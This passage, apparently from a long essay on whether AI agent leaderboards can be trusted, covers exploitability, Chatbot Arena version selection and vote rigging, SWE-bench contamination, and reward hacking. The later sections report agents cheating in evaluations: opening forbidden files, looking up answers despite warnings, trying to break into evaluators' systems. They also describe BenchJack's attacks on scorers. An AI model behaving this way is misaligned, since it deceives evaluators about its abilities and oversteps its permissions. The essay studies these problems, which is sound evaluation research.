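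In the basic version, the search develops a program against a single opponent. The programs from these searches collectively beat or tied 283 of 294 human-written programs, but a single program typically beat only about 28% of them. Each had mostly learned to beat its own training opponent. In the full version, every new program has to do well in battles that include all the previous champions, which stay unchanged. Kumar and colleagues kept the old champions because earlier research had found that this reduces cycling. Over many rounds, the programs got better against human-written programs that the search had not used. Those human-written programs are an independent check, since doing well against the champions could simply reflect training on them.

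CodeClash has a similar check, a ladder of human-written programs ranked by strength. There are 58 programs for the robot-team game and 264 for Core War. A model starts with the weakest program and edits it over seven rounds against each opponent. To advance, it must win the last round and a majority of the seven rounds, according to the main text, though the appendix requires only three wins.

No model finished either ladder, but it is unclear how far the models climbed. GPT-5 mini scored 57 of 58 on one ladder and 260 of 264 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 and 205. In the paper's text, higher numbers are better, which would put GPT-5 mini near the top of both ladders even though it had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models. But Yang and colleagues also report that the ladder broadly agrees with the main ranking and that models remain far behind human experts. Those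 statements make more sense if the numbering starts at the strongest program. Yang and colleagues separately report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to win even one round against an expert's program.

*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a contest with 2026 models, shows how a fixed opponent can help compare versions. A coding agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. Another agent reviews the change without knowing that there is a bug. To rule out impossible tasks, a fresh copy of the agent that wrote the change must first find and repair the bug under the same conditions. The agents create their tasks before the matches and do not learn from one match to the next.

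The tournament had 11 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool came first by repairing 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed. Claude Opus 4.8 in a simple harness came second, largely because it wrote difficult tasks. The same model came eighth in Anthropic's coding tool. It repaired bugs almost as well there, but opponents failed its tasks only 7.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% in the simple harness. A user who only wants bugs repaired would therefore learn little from the gap between second and eighth place.

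Minn and colleagues also gave tasks from several versions of one model family to the same solver. The solver failed 42.9% of the time on tasks by the newest version, compared with 4.0% on tasks by older versions. They call this preliminary evidence that better models write harder tasks. The evidence would be stronger with several solvers, because the bugs in the newest version's tasks might happen to match this solver's weaknesses. Success against one opponent can be misleading, as Kumar and colleagues' specialists show.

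Fixed opponents also become less useful once models have trained on records of their games, because a model's results against those opponents no longer show how well it handles unfamiliar ones. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) already uses records of the original CodeClash tournaments in its experiments.

### Average and worst-case strength

Even a large collection of fixed opponents measures average strength. Exploitability is how much an opponent built to beat a particular agent can win from it. In a game where equally good players average 0.5, one can write it as

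exploitability = 0.5 − the agent's score against its most effective opponent

Suppose 80% of the players in a rock-paper-scissors contest always play scissors, 10% always play rock and 10% always play paper.

| Strategy | Average score in this field | Score against its most effective opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.85 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always plays rock wins the contest, but it loses every game to an opponent that notices the pattern. Adding one such opponent to a large field would hardly change the agent's average win rate. An agent that wins 90% of its games against 99 ordinary rivals and 3% against one that exploits it still averages 89%.

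Researchers cannot test a complex agent against every possible opponent, so they usually train one opponent to beat it and measure how well that opponent does. This gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because a longer search might find a more effective opponent.

The best-known example involves KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent loses to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its most effective trick leads KataGo to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones and let the opponent capture it. The trick also worked on other strong Go programs, and a human expert could learn it and win without a computer's help.

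These results form a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the special opponent, and the special opponent beats KataGo. No ranking based on games between ordinary players would have revealed this cycle.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training Go programs on positions that contained the trick, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of the neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations of the same trick.

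Language-model agents have exploitable weaknesses too. In Magentic Marketplace, a seller could gain a large advantage by making the first offer, and in MIT's negotiation contest, some entries manipulated rival models into revealing private information. Language models can also help build specialised opponents. Kumar and colleagues used them this way in a search that targeted short programs rather than language-model agents.

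The CodeClash models gained little from seeing their rivals' code, but they had at most 30 steps per round and often skipped testing, so the result may not show that language models are poor at finding such weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues' search tested every change in a simulator, and an attacker that can make enough attempts does not need a model that understands its target.

A purpose-built opponent may be unrealistic. KataGo's attackers could practise against a fixed copy of it, but most of an agent's counterparts in ordinary use have neither the access nor the motive to do that. For an agent that schedules meetings among colleagues, average performance is probably a better guide than worst-case performance. A low worst-case score could lead a buyer to reject a useful agent because of a situation it will never meet.

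The objection is weaker for agents that handle money. A company may run the same shopping agent for millions of customers, so a seller who finds a message that makes it overpay can reuse that message. The seller can practise by making ordinary offers, without access to the agent's code. Other sellers can then copy the message without searching for one themselves, much as people learned to beat Go programs. Changing the agent often would make practice harder, but KataGo still had a weakness after retraining, which suggests that this may not be enough.

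A buyer of such an agent needs to know its average score against likely counterparts and the worst result that a deliberate search could find. The worst result means little without details of the search, including how many attempts the attacker had and what it could see, because a brief search can make a very exploitable agent look safe.

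## Developers who fit their agents to the test

Organisers can watch agents revise their work between rounds, but developers usually revise the agents themselves in private. The published ranking rarely shows how many versions they tried or what they trained on. Premise 3 of the argument from first place is that the ranking did not come from repeated tries or from training on the test.

Suppose the haggler's developer wants it to rank higher in the bicycle market. She could enter 20 versions that differ only in wording and publish the best score. She could learn which sellers are in the test and write their lowest prices into the agent's instructions. Or she could let the agent practise on thousands of other simulated bicycle sales.

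If the 20 versions are equally good, the best score among them is due to luck and will not repeat. Knowing the sellers' lowest prices is useless in a market with new sellers. Both are examples of overfitting, in which an agent improves on a particular test but not on new cases of the same task. Practice gives the agent a real skill, which would help it with new bicycle sellers but perhaps not with renting a flat.

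### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose a company has 27 equally strong versions of a model. Each receives a rating with a standard error of 10 points, which is the typical size of the chance error. Some ratings come out too high and others too low, and the company publishes only the highest. On average, that rating is too high by

overstatement = standard error × e(N)

e(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 27 draws it is about 2.0, so the published rating is about 20 points too high.

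| Versions tried | Overstatement, standard error 10 | Overstatement, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Trying more versions soon adds little to the overstatement, but the accuracy of the ratings affects it a lot. Four times as many matches would halve the standard error and therefore the overstatement. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of matches, but it can make a difference of several places on a leaderboard as crowded as Chatbot Arena's.

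In practice, versions differ in strength, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose the true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the best of 27 will on average be 28 points above the mean. True strength and chance contribute equally to the spread, so the winner is on average about 14 points stronger than the mean, and the rest of its lead is luck.

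### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes, reports that some companies could test many versions privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025 (43 including the site's separate leaderboard for vision models), 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

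They also tried the method themselves. Two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can still benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher score. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10, as in the example above.

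The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the advantage. The April 2025 version of the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. Arena's own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

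Arena's figure is plausible. For evenly matched models, a simple calculation gives a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, close to the last column of the table, and about 11 points after 1,000 votes. Arena typically collects more than the 1,000 votes its policy requires, but the overstatement could be about twice as large for a model near that minimum.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that appears to be part of Arena's reply, objects that the paper's simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and argues that a benchmark should help a company find its best model. The objection is fair for the 14 points in the example that come from real differences. But the company has found the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best for other work. A company that can test 27 versions is also more likely to find such a version than one that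 tests a single version.

An experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but users found that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. A reader who chose Llama 4 because of that rank would have received a different model from the one ranked.

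Testing on Arena also gives companies data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. This data can help companies win future votes because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts the researchers saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

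To measure the benefit, they trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, but varied the share that came from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
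|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers describe this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. It could equally be a real but narrow skill, because a model can get better at answering open questions without improving on a multiple-choice test. A new set of open questions from people who don't use Arena would have been a better check. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result does not show how much a model would gain in live votes. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help with Arena-like prompts, but the 112% gain can't be converted into a number of places on the leaderboard.

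Part of the disagreement about data concerns which models count as open. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. The paper counts open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which received 8.9%. The two groups together received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

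Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Arena's latest valuation as $3.1 billion. The dispute matters for agents too, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists a separate Agent Arena.

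The researchers wanted Arena to publish every private result and limit each company to a few versions at a time, for example three. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires neither. Companies may still test several versions and withdraw them, subject to capacity. But Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. For a listing based on early access, the company must also confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

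New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a rating. Suppose a rating is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes. If Arena counts old and new votes equally, the error will fall to about 10 points after 1,200 new votes and about 5 points after 3,600. Counting only the new votes would remove the error immediately, but the policy does not specify whether Arena does this. Neither approach removes the advantage of having more versions to choose from.

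### Vote manipulation

Someone can also change a ranking without changing any model. Although the answers on Chatbot Arena are anonymous, a person who recognises a model's writing habits can vote for it regardless of the quality of its answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand such votes could change the order near the top if the site had no effective defences.

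Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's ranking. The Bradley-Terry method fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two models can also affect a third, and a manipulator does not have to wait for the favoured model to appear. Both teams ran simulations based on past votes and did not manipulate the live leaderboard. When the first of these papers appeared, Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings this way.

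Arena already limited how often people could vote and looked for bots and suspicious users. It worked with one of the research teams on further defences, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. In July 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, also strengthened its filters, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One filter removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. Another limits how often the same prompt counts and removes about 10% of votes. This second filter should also reduce the benefit of training on popular prompts.

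These measures make manipulation harder, but when scores are close, a few votes can still change the order. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that the researchers who changed Chatbot Arena's leader by removing two votes had to remove 92 of 3,355 to change the leader on another benchmark, MT-bench. The researchers think this is because MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But expert judges cost more, and 80 fixed questions are easier to train on.

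### SWE-bench and its successors

Users of Chatbot Arena can always ask something new, but many benchmarks for coding agents use a fixed list of tasks from public software projects, so developers may train on the answers without intending to. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request and the code as it was before programmers resolved the bug or request. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. In 2024, OpenAI hired software engineers to remove faulty tasks and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

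The screening missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test, for example, required a specific function name that the task description did not give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

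At least 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore faulty. An agent that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, a model can gain an advantage by remembering the original solution, including details it could not have worked out from the description.

OpenAI found signs of this in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

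OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. All three models reproduced original solutions or exact details of some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so another model checked the strongest examples to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

These examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but weaker evidence that the ranking is wrong. OpenAI reports that this exposure made success more likely but did not publish how many points each model gained from it. If they all gained about the same, their order could still be right. OpenAI's claim that new score gains increasingly reflect exposure may be true, but the published examples alone do not establish it.

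OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

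If that estimate is right, sound tasks make up only 70% of the benchmark, so the top model's score of 80.3% includes at least 10 points from broken tasks. Some of those points may have come from tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers thought was the main problem with 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also have guessed unstated requirements correctly or remembered them from training. OpenAI found some exposure in SWE-bench Pro, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word.

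Both audits have limits that matter for a ranking. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and it chose the tasks for the first audit by looking at where its own model had failed. This method is good for finding tests that reject correct work but poor for finding tests that accept bad work, because a model passes those. It could also favour OpenAI if rivals had honestly solved some of the rejected tasks. In the second audit, the review team included OpenAI's agents.

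But there is no sign that OpenAI distorted the results in its favour. It reported exposure in its own model and withdrew its own recommendation. The engineers in the second audit also judged more tasks broken than OpenAI's agents did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. The most useful next step would be to rescore all the models on only the sound tasks. If the ranking stayed the same, the faults would matter much less to someone choosing between agents.

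### Evidence that reused tests can keep their order

Machine learning researchers have worried for decades that people would overfit a test by using it repeatedly. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle for this problem. Entrants can submit many times and see their score on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on another part that they cannot use for feedback. The researchers compared the two sets of scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

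Developers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet's test images for years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Classifiers that had gained more on the old images also gained more on the new ones, and one would expect the opposite if their progress had come from overfitting. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

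These results are strong evidence that heavy use does not always make a leaderboard wrong. They also show that a lower score on fresh tasks does not by itself prove overfitting, because the new tasks may be harder for every model. But the results may not apply to agents, for several reasons.

Agent benchmarks are much smaller than ImageNet, whose usual test set has 50,000 images. A score of 75% on ImageNet has a standard error of about 0.2 points, while a score of 80% on an agent benchmark with 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. By the formula above, publishing the best of 27 equally good versions could raise the score by as much as 0.4 points on ImageNet and 3.6 points on the agent benchmark. The real effect would usually be smaller, because similar versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

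Developers of agents also get much more information from each attempt. A Kaggle entrant mainly sees a score, and organisers can limit even that. An agent's developer can often read every action, error message and test result, find out why the agent failed and fix that failure. The fix may help on other tasks, or it may work only on that one.

The most important difference is in the training data. The studies of Kaggle and ImageNet examined what happens when people use test scores to choose between programs, but not what happens when the programs have already seen the answers. Language models train on large parts of the public web, which can include the solutions to a coding benchmark. Some agents can also look up answers during the test, which the next section covers. Developers can even train an agent by trial and error in a copy of the test environment.

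### Practice on the same type of task

Training on the type of task is harder to judge because it produces real skill. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models released after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, which seemed to show that training methods had improved.

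The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks and tested it again. Most of the newer models' advantage disappeared. The older models had apparently lacked practice with this kind of question more than ability. Nobody had broken a rule, and the newer models had not necessarily seen any test questions.

The more useful ranking depends on the buyer. A shop that wants an agent to answer school mathematics questions just like those on the test should choose the one that does it best now, however it learned. A company that plans to train a model for its own work, or anyone who treats the test as a sign of general ability, should care more about the ranking after equal practice. The bicycle agent that has practised thousands of sales may deserve first place for buying bicycles but still be a poor choice for renting a flat.

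Equal practice is harder to arrange for agents than for small language models. Outsiders cannot freely retrain the models behind many leading agents, and training an agent on long tasks is expensive. Testing agents on new tasks is more practical, though the results so far are limited.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested coding agents on newer bug reports from a wider range of projects. One combination of model and harness solved about 19% of them, compared with 43% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. Earlier exposure to SWE-bench Verified may explain part of the drop, but so may harder tasks and less familiar projects in the new set. One agent's lower score also does not show whether its rank would change.

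*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public tasks. On 276 tasks from companies' private code, which is much less likely to be in training data, Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 18% and GPT-5 about 15%. Each private score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so Claude Opus 4.1's lead could easily be chance.

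In CATArena, by contrast, Claude 4 Sonnet was far ahead of GPT-5 at standard poker but far behind it when the rules were changed. Greater familiarity with standard poker may explain the reversal, but the new rules may also have required different skills. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to run many agents on old and new tasks that people find equally difficult. If the agents with the most practice on the old tasks consistently fell furthest in the rankings on the new ones, that would be much stronger evidence against premise 3 than a general fall in scores.

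## Scoring without doing the task

Training on the test changes an agent before the test begins. An agent can also raise its score during the test without its developer's help, as the bicycle buyer did when it entered €1 instead of €180 in the scorer's form. Premise 4 is that the top-ranked agent earned its score by doing the task.

### What counts as reward hacking

The false form is a clear case of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task. Three other buyers could also score surprisingly well.

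One buyer discovers that a seller takes €30 off for anyone who collects the bicycle in person. The organisers had not thought of this, but the solution is clever and legitimate because the agent did get a bicycle for less money. Another buyer misreads €180 as €18 and enters the wrong figure. Its score is wrong, but honest errors like this should lower an agent's score about as often as they raise it. A third buyer knows the sellers' lowest prices because its developer wrote them into its instructions. In that case the developer has cheated, and the ranking fails premise 3 instead.

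Wang and colleagues separate the agent's conduct from the developer's in a similar way. They count an attack on a benchmark as reward hacking only if an ordinary agent could carry it out during an official run, using information it can see. They call it cheating if someone tampers with the agent beforehand.

Honest error is harder to rule out, because it depends on what the agent was trying to do. *Why do models task game* suggests that an agent that fakes success may be following a crude rule of thumb or may have misunderstood what the user wants. Sometimes the agent's record is enough to rule out honest error. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, the model found a colleague's submission,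 wrote that it should not look at it, and opened the file in its next action.

In other cases, it is less clear whether the model knew it was cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about rule-breaking it had detected in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models described the rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. The score is unreliable either way, but the motive helps predict what will happen next, since clearer instructions should help a confused agent more than one that knows it is cheating.

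The definition is harder to apply when no rule forbids the shortcut. Suppose an agent has to break into a practice computer system. Someone has published the solution, the agent has a search engine, and the instructions don't mention looking things up. The agent finds the solution and submits it.

AISI defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly disallow, so the search might not count. NIST goes by the evaluator's intent, so the search would count. Phan and colleagues ask what a sensible person would infer from the assignment. An agent may consult an existing proof if the user just wants a theorem proved, but not if an interviewer wants to see how well it proves theorems, even if neither has listed any forbidden actions.

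Under the definition used here, the search is reward hacking if the score is meant to show how well the agent solves unfamiliar problems. It is not necessarily misconduct, because a security professional would normally look for a known solution and a client would be glad to have it. But the score would mislead a user who needs help with a weakness nobody has written about.

The wording of a task can also make an innocent agent look dishonest. In an earlier chess test, the instructions were to beat the best current chess algorithms, which some agents might reasonably have taken as permission to use a chess engine. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply.

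### How easily a benchmark can be fooled

Wang and colleagues studied past cases of reward hacking and sorted the flaws behind them into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search benchmarks for these flaws. BenchJack works out how a benchmark calculates its scores, lists the flaws, then builds an attack and tests it with the official scoring procedure. The last column below counts the benchmarks, out of ten, in which each class of flaw was a main reason the attack worked. Some benchmarks had two main flaws and are counted twice.

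| Flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring | 4 |
| Misplaced trust | The scorer accepts results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution in its files or online | 2 |
| Unsafe handling of submissions | The scorer runs material from the agent, which can then interfere with it | 2 |
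| Weak text matching | The scorer rewards expected words without checking the whole answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks for something easier than the task | 1 |
| A judge open to manipulation | Text in the answer can influence the language model that marks it | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it does not need, such as unrestricted internet access | 0 |

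The false form in the bicycle market is a case of misplaced trust, because the scorer reads the price from the buyer instead of the seller.

The ten benchmarks, which included SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, covered areas such as programming, web browsing and desktop computer use. BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Its attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task, and on the tenth, AgentBench, they succeeded on fewer than 90% of the tasks. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can be enough to make the whole score meaningless.

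The faulty tests in the previous section mostly rejected correct work, whereas these flaws let agents score without doing the work. The audit shows that the flaws can be exploited, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. BenchJack's only aim was to exploit the benchmark, much as researchers train opponents solely to beat a Go program, and it could study the benchmark's code first. An agent in an ordinary test has a task to do and may never notice the flaw. The audit is therefore strong evidence that these benchmarks need better protection, but it does not show that the top-ranked agents cheated.

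Some agents find such flaws by themselves. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's stored history. If it could not have solved any of those tasks without copying, its score should have been about 61%.

### How often agents take shortcuts unprompted

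Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), at the security company Dreadnode, measured this in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty cybersecurity puzzles from an existing benchmark, Cybench. To solve a puzzle, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents had web search, and solutions to some of the puzzles were online.

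Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first set did not mention cheating. The second, the standard warning, told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the answer from the test's own files. The third, the severe warning, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every run, and a person resolved any remaining disagreements between them.

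| | No instruction | Standard warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Successful runs that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Puzzles solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Without an instruction, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The only model that never tried to cheat, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved no puzzles in this condition and one under each warning. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the records they examined. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their wider definition of cheating, which includes failed attempts, and partly to the absence of a warning in their first condition.

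The 15-point gap probably exaggerates how much cheating raised the scores. The standard condition excludes one model that stopped without attempting most of the puzzles. The other 21 models passed 205 puzzles with no instruction and 204 with the standard warning, while their honest solutions rose from 130 to 174. Many of the models had evidently looked up answers they could have worked out. Under the severe warning, all 22 models solved 34.4% honestly, which is probably a better estimate of their ability than 26.1%. By that estimate, cheating added about 7 points.

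Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the severe warning, but the warning changed how they cheated. Runs with illicit web searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which an agent searched the test's files for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the files under the severe warning but had not done so without one.

AISI's tests already had explicit rules, and every model it examined still tried to break them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Phan and colleagues list reward hacking among the causes of the July 2026 incident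 in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems.

Warnings helped much less in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to build programs that predict values in a table of data, and to score as high as they could on a public test set. The researchers planted a shortcut in each of three tasks and removed it from a second test set that the agents never saw.

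In one task, the same source, such as a customer, appears in both the training data and the public test. The value to predict includes an amount specific to that customer, which no legitimate method can work out from the other columns. An agent can look up the customer's earlier values, but this doesn't help with the new customers in the hidden test. In another task, the training data contains near-duplicates of the test rows. The third task contains only random noise, so a program can beat 50% accuracy only by luck or by fitting to the public answers.

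Seven agents did 180 runs each, and the judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the repeated customers, 72.5% for the near-duplicates and 16.3% for the noise. Half of the runs had an added rule against relying on repeated sources, duplicates and other shortcuts. The rule lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, with most of the reduction coming from GPT-5.4.

In the runs without the rule, agents were asked only for the best public score, so those that used a shortcut could fairly be said to have done what they were told. But more than half of the runs with the rule also used a shortcut. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because six of the seven agents showed that they recognised the problem in the large majority of their hacked runs. The hidden test results also support the judges' decisions. In the two tasks that involved predicting a number, error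 typically rose from the public to the hidden test by about 1.0 in hacked runs and 0.01 in the rest. However, the judges had seen these results, so they are not independent confirmation.

Two differences may explain why warnings worked better on the cybersecurity puzzles. An agent can follow a rule against searching for a solution by not searching, but ordinary modelling methods can pick up a duplicate without special effort, so avoiding it takes extra work and lowers the public score. The two studies also tested partly different models, although GPT-5.4 responded well to the warning in both.

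### Ranking agents by how often they cheat

A buyer might also want a ranking of how often agents cheat. CheatBench, by Phan and colleagues, provides one using ten categories of task. Nine of them give the agent a way to cheat, such as a file containing another candidate's work. An agent that comes across such material while exploring its files is counted as cheating only if it then tries to use it. The tenth measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion. The overall score is a simple average of the ten. The table shows eight of the nine agents.

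| Agent | Overall | Software engineering | Knowledge work | Board games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | 100% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 55% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% | 94% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 40% | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 55% | 100% |

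Claude Opus 5.5 is far ahead overall, but the order of the other models depends heavily on the category. Muse Spark 1.3 comes second overall, yet it looked for the existing fix in half of the software tasks. GPT-6 Sol never looked for it, although its overall rate is 72%. A company choosing a coding agent would do better to look at the software column than at the average.

The ranking also changes over time. On 22 September 2026, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* reported that GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 48.2%. Its rate has hardly changed since, but three other models now rank ahead of it, including Claude Fable 5.1, which was already in the earlier ranking.

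Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. Comparing the two studies in the previous subsection suggests that this caution is important, because how often an agent cheats with one kind of shortcut is a poor guide to how often it will cheat with another. Of the six models tested in both studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-highest rate of hacking on Prasad and colleagues' data tasks when given no warning (74% of runs), but the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating on the cybersecurity puzzles (17%). GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest rate on the data tasks (62%) and the highest on the puzzles (57%).

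An agent can also look honest because it does little work. Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest rate in Prasad and colleagues' study, at 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among runs with recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

### Whether the order changes without the cheating

Cheating affects a performance ranking only if some agents gain more from it than others. The gains were very unequal in Kouremetis and colleagues' study. The table gives the number of puzzles, out of 23, for six of the models.

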